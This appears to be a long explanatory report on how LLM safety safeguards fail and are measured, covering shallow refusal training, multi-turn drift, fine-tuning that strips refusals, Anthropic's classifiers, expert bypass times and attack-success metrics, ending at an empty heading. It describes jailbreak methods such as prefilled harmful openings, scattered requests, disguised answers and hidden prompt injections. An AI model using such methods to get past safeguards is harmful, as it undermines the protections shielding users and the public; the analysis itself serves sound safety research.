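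*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) supports this prediction. It tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request that the text stated directly, but they refused less reliably when they had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. Their training had not taught them to refuse all the harmful requests they could infer. Larger models may do better, but the same gap could appear in them when the inferences are harder.

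The evidence for both explanations is still indirect, because outsiders can't inspect how companies train their leading models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are poorly understood. Wei and colleagues' strongest attacks exploited both weaknesses at once, so a successful attack doesn't necessarily show which one made it work.

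### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked at where in an answer safety training has its effect. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model has a 50% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request and an 80% chance of continuing once it has started. The overall risk of a harmful answer is then 40%. If training lowers the first probability to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall risk falls to 0.08%. The model looks very safe, but anything that gets it past the opening raises the risk to 80%.

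Qi and colleagues found that the first few words of a reply strongly affected whether Meta's Llama 2 produced harmful content. The safety-trained version began its reply with one of two stock phrases for 96% of 330 harmful instructions. The version without safety training gave harmful answers 69% of the time, but the rate fell to between 2% and 16% when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal. When they instead gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases, and in 57% when they supplied 40 tokens.

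Ordinary training makes this shortcut easy to learn. People who write example replies don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful continuation for a grader to penalise.

Qi and colleagues then trained the model on 256 examples of answers that began harmfully and turned into refusals. The rate after five supplied tokens fell from 42% to 3%, with little loss of general usefulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly deepened safety by training in stages. Its method suppressed the text between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. Shallow safety therefore results from how developers train models, and they can reduce it.

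A reasoning model might have an advantage here because it can reconsider a request before it answers. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on four open models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal activity at the first reasoning token. Depending on the model, the classifier was right about 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. The word at that position was almost useless as a predictor.

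Reasoning also changed few outcomes. Switching it on left the usual decision the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Passages where a model seemed to weigh the request often came when the outcome was already nearly certain. These findings revise the account by Qi and colleagues, because the decision in these models seems to form as the model finishes reading the prompt, before it writes anything. However, predicting a decision doesn't prove what causes it, and an early decision is reasonable when a request is obviously harmful or harmless.

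*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found a different failure in some poorly trained reasoning models. Their internal activity indicated refusal during the reasoning, but this signal dropped sharply just before the answer. Switching off a small set of attention components brought the attack success rate below 10%. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. Both studies suggest that written reasoning about safety is poor evidence that the answer will be safe.

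### Why long conversations are harder to guard

A user can divide a harmful aim into messages that each look harmless. The model's replies also become part of the text it continues, so a series of detailed, cooperative answers makes another one more likely. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that handle both images and text, suggests both explanations. Its attacks succeeded less often when the harmful aim appeared early in the conversation.

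Safety training on single requests may not carry over to longer conversations. In an example from *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a small model responded safely to a harmful request in one message but drifted into unsafe advice when the same aim was spread over four messages. This again looks like mismatched generalisation, and training on conversations of up to ten turns narrowed the gap.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that nearly all responses were safe at the start of a conversation, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh turn. In conversations that ran to 101 turns, the share of safe responses from one open model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, fell to 15%. The simulated user's messages became safer later on, which suggests that earlier turns, and not only the latest message, affected the safety of the model's replies.

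Longer attacks may have an advantage partly because they get more attempts. *TRACE* (2026) cites earlier work in which trying variations of a single message recovered much of the benefit of a longer attack. A fair comparison would therefore give both kinds of attack the same number of attempts.

Safety can also weaken when nobody is trying to bypass it. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company as acknowledging that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line at first, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates meant to detect risk that builds up over time.

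### Why one fix leaves similar attacks open

After someone reports a jailbreak, a developer can train the model to refuse that prompt and close variations. Wei and colleagues found signs that Anthropic had done this with role play in Claude v1.3. Every role-play attack failed, and the model even refused a harmless request presented the same way. Other methods still worked, and at least one of the 28 attacks the researchers counted succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

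Attackers can also combine techniques. Ten techniques give 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, far more than a developer is likely to test by hand. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that a model can resist techniques individually but still fail when an attacker combines them.

Blocking a whole class of attacks requires the model to detect harmful content however the request is disguised. Checking the model's answer helps, because many disguised requests lead to the same dangerous instructions. But an attacker can also ask for a disguised answer, so the safeguard still has to detect harmful content in any form the model can write.

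### What persistence adds

Even a very low success rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each try has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 tries, it is about 95%.

Real tries aren't independent. Ri and colleagues found that once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, repeated continuations nearly always reached the same decision. Some requests may therefore fail almost every time, while others nearly always work. The table shows how much this matters when the average success rate is 1% in every case:

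| How the 1% arises | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at the same request |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on each try | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance on each try, and the rest never work | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, and the rest never do | 1% |

The 63% figure can therefore be far too high for someone who keeps sending the same prompt. It can also be too low for a skilled attacker who changes the prompt after each failure, because later tries may have a better chance than the first. In Wei and colleagues' tests on Claude v1.3, no single method worked on more than 84% of the requests, but at least one method worked on every request.

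Changing the settings that control randomness can have a similar effect. The safety-trained Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues tested almost never gave harmful answers under normal settings, but varying them raised the attack success rate to 55% on the same requests. People using a chatbot app usually can't change these settings, and the company running the model can also detect repeated attempts and block the account.

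### When anyone can retrain the model

That limit doesn't apply to an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor use, close accounts or make people install a safer version. Users can also bypass the safety training by changing the weights, without needing a clever prompt.

A little retraining can undo safety training. Qi and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model all the subjects in the test, which is strong evidence that it already had the knowledge. Retraining on a harmless task can also weaken safety by accident. Retraining the model to summarise conversations raised the rate from 1.5% to 23.4%.

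The researchers reduced the damage by limiting how much retraining could change the first few tokens of an answer. With this limit, the rate was 4.6% after retraining on the harmful examples. A company that lets customers retrain a model on its servers could enforce the limit, but someone with a private copy of the weights can ignore it.

Removing refusals has become easier and more common. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later put the figure above 8,000. These are counts of listings, which can include many versions of the same model, and they don't show how many people use the models or for what.

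Retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on tasks, according to guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A company that downloads a modified copy may not notice that the original safeguards are missing, so Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking that the file matches the one the developer published.

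Openness also has security benefits. CBS News reports that after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on Claude models had wrongly flagged its work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July letter that defenders need access to models comparable to those attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

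For an open-weight model, testers need to know how dangerous it becomes after hostile retraining, because retraining may remove its refusals. OpenAI tested this before releasing its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company retrained a model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. They object that this standard shifts with each release, because every new model raises the level of danger against which a developer can judge the next one.

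## Safety classifiers and the effort a bypass takes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can supplement safety training with safety classifiers around the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such classifiers out. The best-documented ones are Anthropic's, which it built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design.

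### What the classifiers read

The original design had two classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt before Claude began to answer. The output classifier read only Claude's answer and updated its estimate of the danger after every token. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. (With Claude Fable, a flag usually sends the request to an Opus model instead.)

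Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained further using a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers covering both kinds of content, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might flag all chemistry. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The researchers also add harmless requests from contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

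### The prototype and the practical version

The paper's two main results come from different systems. Anthropic tested a prototype through a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get Claude to answer ten dangerous questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and none got fully detailed answers to more than five.

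But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a usable product. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The new version also raised computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers.

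This test included kinds of attack that were absent from the training data, and some that the researchers had designed to get past classifiers. But the set of attacks was fixed, whereas a person can change an attack after it fails. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model guarded by classifiers. Anthropic's post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. In the last two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The four shared $55,000.

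The participants had some help that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the original design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the prompt. These methods made Claude less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The large difference between the two suggests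 that attackers could find disguises that reduce Claude's capability even less.

The researchers replaced the input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This cost 50% more than the original pair, so they had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Cascades that try a weak model first use the same idea, but here the small classifier only has to decide which exchanges need a closer look.

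In the final version, the cheap stage is a *linear probe*, which reads Claude's own internal activity. At each token it calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is a list of numbers describing the activity, w and b are numbers learned in training, and the function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Claude has already computed a to write its answer, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

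A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat a shared, harmless opening as partly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

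The table compares the four systems. A serious bypass is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Queries refused | Serious bypasses | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
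| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. Its claim of an 87% drop in refusals is less convincing because it compares the 0.05% in the table with the 0.38 points from 2025, which came from a different test and counted conversations instead of queries. Compared with the original pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

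The security gain is probably real but hard to measure from so few bypasses. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had eight, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is decent evidence for reading the prompt and answer together, but it doesn't show which of the newer systems is safest. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

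Four attacks on the original pair of classifiers got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work each. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found such an attack on either two-stage system, and participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final one. However, experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that has no probe.

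### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false positives. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 54 would be correct.

The table adds two other classifiers, also with invented rates:

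| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Flags per million requests | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 0.5% | 5,095 | 1 in 54 |
| Lower threshold | 99% | 2% | 20,097 | 1 in 203 |
| Better classifier | 95% | 0.05% | 595 | 1 in 6 |

Lowering the threshold stops four more harmful requests but also blocks an additional 15,000 or so harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if one of the four could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if the worst outcome is an offensive joke. A better classifier avoids most of this trade-off, and Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Fable 5 with that aim.

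Most of a system's refusals can be mistakes even when its refusal rate is low. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. If only 100 in a million were harmful, at least 400 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes. Nobody outside the company knows what share of requests is harmful.

Two stages work well because of the same arithmetic. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, or 55,000 requests in a million. If these included 95 of the 100 harmful ones, about one in 580 requests reaching the larger classifier would be harmful, compared with one in 10,000 across all traffic.

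Banning someone for a single flag would be unfair if 53 flags in 54 are wrong, but repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a harmless user who sent 100 unrelated requests would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting five or more flags. Someone trying one jailbreak after another would probably get many, but so would a virologist, whose requests are all on the same subject. The company therefore has to look at what the person is doing as well as count the flags.

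### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a *safety margin*. Requests have to look very clearly safe to get through, so disguised harmful requests are more likely to be blocked. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

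| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
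| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, studying for certificates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The second row shows the limits of any classifier that reads only text. A *penetration tester*, who attacks a company's systems with its permission to find the weak points, may type exactly the same request as a criminal. No threshold can separate the two. Anthropic would need to know who is asking and whether they have permission, which its verification programmes are meant to establish.

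What counts as high risk also changes as other companies' models improve. If every leading model can find a certain kind of flaw, blocking Fable from finding it does little to hinder attackers and stops defenders from using Fable to fix it. A classifier that was set correctly may therefore become too strict within six months.

The margin can also make a successful bypass less serious, because the jailbreak may only let through a harmless request that the classifier would otherwise block. Anthropic thought that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June were of this kind. In the best-known case, researchers at Amazon got Fable to find software flaws and, once, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their method in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic is judging its own product, though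 it says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

### How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

If every safeguard eventually fails, knowing how much work a bypass takes is more useful than knowing whether one exists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures this work in expert time. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

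The time they needed varied enormously. The table combines the report's main comparison with figures from Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of UK AISI's red team:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both for biological misuse | 10 minutes (older system) | Over 7 hours (newer system) |
| One model, different subjects | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
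| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The time needed for a bypass rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, but part of that increase reflects what the testers already knew. They broke the older system with a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. For the newer system, they had to develop an attack themselves. If they had published it, the next person might have needed only minutes to break the system, until the developer fixed the weakness. Blocking known attacks is still a real improvement, since most people who want to misuse a model can't invent new ones. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

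Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". His team has also improved its methods over two years, so if a bypass still takes the same time, safeguards could have become stronger. The figures come from one team and only a few systems, and they are better evidence of large differences than of exact ratios.

More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. A company can also protect one subject heavily and leave another almost unguarded, as the second row of the table shows. This partly explains why a new model can look very secure in its system card but produce something offensive on social media the same day.

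### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours measure the effort a bypass takes only when a person does the work. Once a program can search for attacks, an attacker may mainly need computing power and accounts that the company hasn't yet closed.

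The latest published bypass time from UK AISI's team is from May. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. The testers sent another system, which the article doesn't name, thousands of automated prompts until it gave dangerous instructions.

The six hours needed to bypass the safeguards on a cybersecurity request suggest that strong protection has spread beyond biology. In 2025, Davies needed only about 10 minutes for subjects other than biology on the model he described. The comparison is loose because the models differ and the article doesn't say whether the six-hour attack was universal.

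Some other companies seem to have made much less progress. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its tests in July, while an attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Withstanding one organisation's tests doesn't prove that a model can't be jailbroken. The public challenge of 2025 would also have looked like a complete success if it had ended after five days.

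The evidence therefore supports both the companies that report progress and the testers who say that every system can be broken. A bypass now takes much more effort in the few subjects that some companies guard heavily, above all biological weapons and more recently cybersecurity. In other subjects, and at companies that have invested less, it can still take little effort. Defences also look strongest just after their designers have tested them, because attackers haven't yet had time to adapt. Davies expects attacks to keep getting more sophisticated and thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against determined opponents.

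The value of a strong safeguard also depends on what other models an attacker can use. An attacker who can get the same help from a weakly guarded model has no reason to spend days on Fable. The safeguard matters most when the guarded model can do something the others can't, and that advantage doesn't last, because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models can still delay widespread misuse. That would give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws before cheaper models can find them.

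## How jailbreaks are measured and rated

Few tests of how well a model resists jailbreaks still measure expert hours or search costs. Most report an attack success rate, which can differ widely between two careful tests of the same model. The rate also doesn't measure how much harm a successful attack could do. Measuring that harm became urgent in June 2026, when one reported jailbreak led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5.

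### What an attack success rate depends on

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which members of the public try to break AI models for prizes, and it publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one set of results, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Only 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once.

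Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of breaking a model, practically anyone who sent that many would have succeeded. Many participants probably sent far fewer, and skill must also have mattered, since the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each. So 2.8% is a poor estimate of the success rate for either a beginner or an expert.

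The choice of requests matters just as much. Many tests use openly harmful requests, which should be the easiest for a model to recognise. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. The company Scale AI built it with the government testing centre CAISI, now called CAISSI. Models usually answered the questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. It would make little sense to count every such answer as a successful attack, because a chemist might have a good reason to ask.

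The simplest way to judge the answers is to count everything except a refusal as a success. This overstates the danger because a model can agree to help and then write something vague or useless. StrongREJECT, the academic test that OpenAI used on GPT-5, is meant to avoid this by grading how specific and convincing an answer is. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and gives empty answers to 35, partly useful answers to 15 and detailed, correct answers to 10. Counting non-refusals gives a success rate of 60%. Counting only the detailed answers gives 10%, and adding half credit for the partly useful ones gives 17.5%.

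Jailbreaks can make empty answers more common, because disguising a request may make the model less capable, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Even without a disguise, a detailed answer may be wrong. On DualChem, models were right about half the time, and the best about 67%. A non-expert judge could easily mistake a confident but incorrect procedure for a dangerous one.

Scale AI's *Fortress* contains roughly 1,000 harmful prompts written by experts. Each prompt has its own marking guide, which a panel of language models uses to grade responses. The test also pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one. Without these, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

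Finally, the tester may attack the bare model or the whole product. In October 2025, NBC News reported that GPT-5 had refused harmful requests in all 20 of its tests. But it tricked GPT-5-mini in 49% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*, and ChatGPT switched people to that model when they reached their usage limits. Testing only GPT-5 would have missed this weakness in the product. (Twenty tests are also too few to show that GPT-5 itself was secure. A model that failed 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of passing all 20.)

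Safety classifiers can make the product much safer than the bare model. Testing the whole product better reflects what an attacker would face, but the results are harder to explain or repeat. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), said that moving from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together, adds "a lot more sources of variance".

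### The resilience gap

A model may give harmful answers to some requests without any jailbreak. If it does so 10% of the time normally and 30% of the time under attack, the 30% overstates what the jailbreaks added. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes measuring the difference. MLCommons, an industry and academic group that develops AI benchmarks, calls it the *resilience gap*:

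resilience gap = safety score on ordinary harmful requests − safety score under jailbreak attack

The tester first scores the model on a standard set of harmful requests, then repeats the test with a fixed set of common jailbreak techniques. The same automated judge scores both rounds, so a difference in scores can't come from one round having a stricter judge. In the draft version of the benchmark, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower grade.

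The gap between a model's safety scores with and without jailbreaks shows how much they affect it, but it is a bad way to rank models. A model whose score falls from 95% to 75% has a larger gap than one that falls from 60% to 50%, but is still much safer. A fixed set of attacks also can't show how well a model resists an attacker who learns from each failure.

### Cisco's tests of longer conversations

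Cisco, which sells security products, published a study in May 2026 that compared attacks in a single message with attacks over several. Its researchers tested 15 models from five companies with about 30,000 single messages and 1,456 conversations. These are some of the attack success rates in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*:

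| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The increase for most models agrees with the earlier evidence that long conversations are harder to guard. A developer that published only GPT-5.4's 2.7% would give a very flattering picture. Settings also mattered, as turning on reasoning cut Grok's rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco found no public benchmark or model documentation disclosing this kind of difference.

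But the Amazon result suggests that the two tests differed in more than length. An attacker with five messages can stop after the first, so if both tests had used the same requests and techniques, the longer attack should have worked at least as often. Instead, the success rate against Nova Micro fell by more than half. The single messages may have used techniques that worked especially well on Amazon's models but were missing from the conversations.

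The smaller differences between models are also uncertain. If Cisco divided its conversations evenly, it tested each model in only about 97. A measured rate of 20% would then have a margin of error of about eight points, so GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 could be equally resistant. The difference between Opus and Grok is too large to be explained by sampling error.

Press coverage later mixed this study with another. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained potentially dangerous biological information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* summarises the investigation but gives no success rates. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) puts success rates as high as 88% next to the biology finding. That number matches Grok's result in May,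 which covered many kinds of harmful request, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of getting help with a biological weapon.

### Reusable attacks and single attempts

FAR.AI used a stricter definition of success for the leaderboard it launched in July. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) explains that the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques. They ran 1,000 random combinations against each of four models, then 500 that experts had helped design.

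On Grok 4.5, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks and expert-guided search found 385. If each combination counted once, about 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the guided ones worked. An average over all 1,500 would not show this difference. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the tests, which used a search that cost about $14,200.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is good evidence that some companies had blocked known techniques and others hadn't, but it is weaker evidence about new techniques. Only five days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he is unlikely to have been trying to discredit its leaderboard.

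Gray Swan's tracker, which the company launched on 1 December 2026, measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on requests about chemical and biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 1.4% of the time on chemical requests and 2.9% on biological ones, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates look far better than Cisco's, but the models are newer, the requests are different and companies guard these subjects more heavily. Gray Swan also found that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

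| Test | Type of attack | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, May 2026 | Single messages and conversations averaging about five messages | One harmful answer |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | Combinations of publicly known techniques | One attack that works on over 75% of requests in a subject |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | Jailbreaks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons | A break within one attempt |

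Some of these testers earn money from the problem they measure. Cisco's researchers concluded that companies need protection outside the model, which is the kind of product Cisco sells. FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it tests models for developers before release. Gray Swan also does private work for AI companies. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, and Nvidia's model came last on one of the other five. This is some evidence against favouritism, but outsiders can't fully check the results because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private.

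### When the attacker is not the user

Nvidia's model did badly on *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that an AI system reads while working for someone else. CAISI also calls this agent hijacking. Unlike in an ordinary jailbreak, where the user tries to misuse the model, the user is the victim, and the system might leak their data or take an action they never asked for. SC Media's headline calls Cisco's attacks "prompt injection", but in those tests the harmful requests came from the user.

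Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different defences. A system should usually refuse a harmful request from a user, but if it finds a hidden instruction in an email, it should ignore the instruction and carry on with the task. The hidden instruction might ask for something harmless, such as forwarding a document, so a classifier that looks for dangerous subjects could easily miss it.

Attackers may also be able to hide the results of their attacks. Gray Swan, government institutes and several AI companies tested this in a contest where participants had to hijack a system without the user noticing (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that no model withstood every attack.

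In Gray Swan's newer benchmark, a model's failure rate is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, 2.3% and 2.5%, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's rate would mean that each attack had about a 17% chance.

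This makes the tracker easy to misread. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% on biological misuse is for a single attempt and would become 36% with 15 independent attempts, so it is not as close to Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.5% on injection as it looks. Readers can't tell from these figures which model is safer, because the two tests measure different things.

The summary of Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that attacks in an earlier contest had a 100% success rate, but also that only one in every 25 chats (4%) produced a violation. The first figure presumably means that persistent attackers eventually broke every target. The 4% matters more to a company whose system reads millions of emails, and the 100% to one that expects a determined attacker.

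### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

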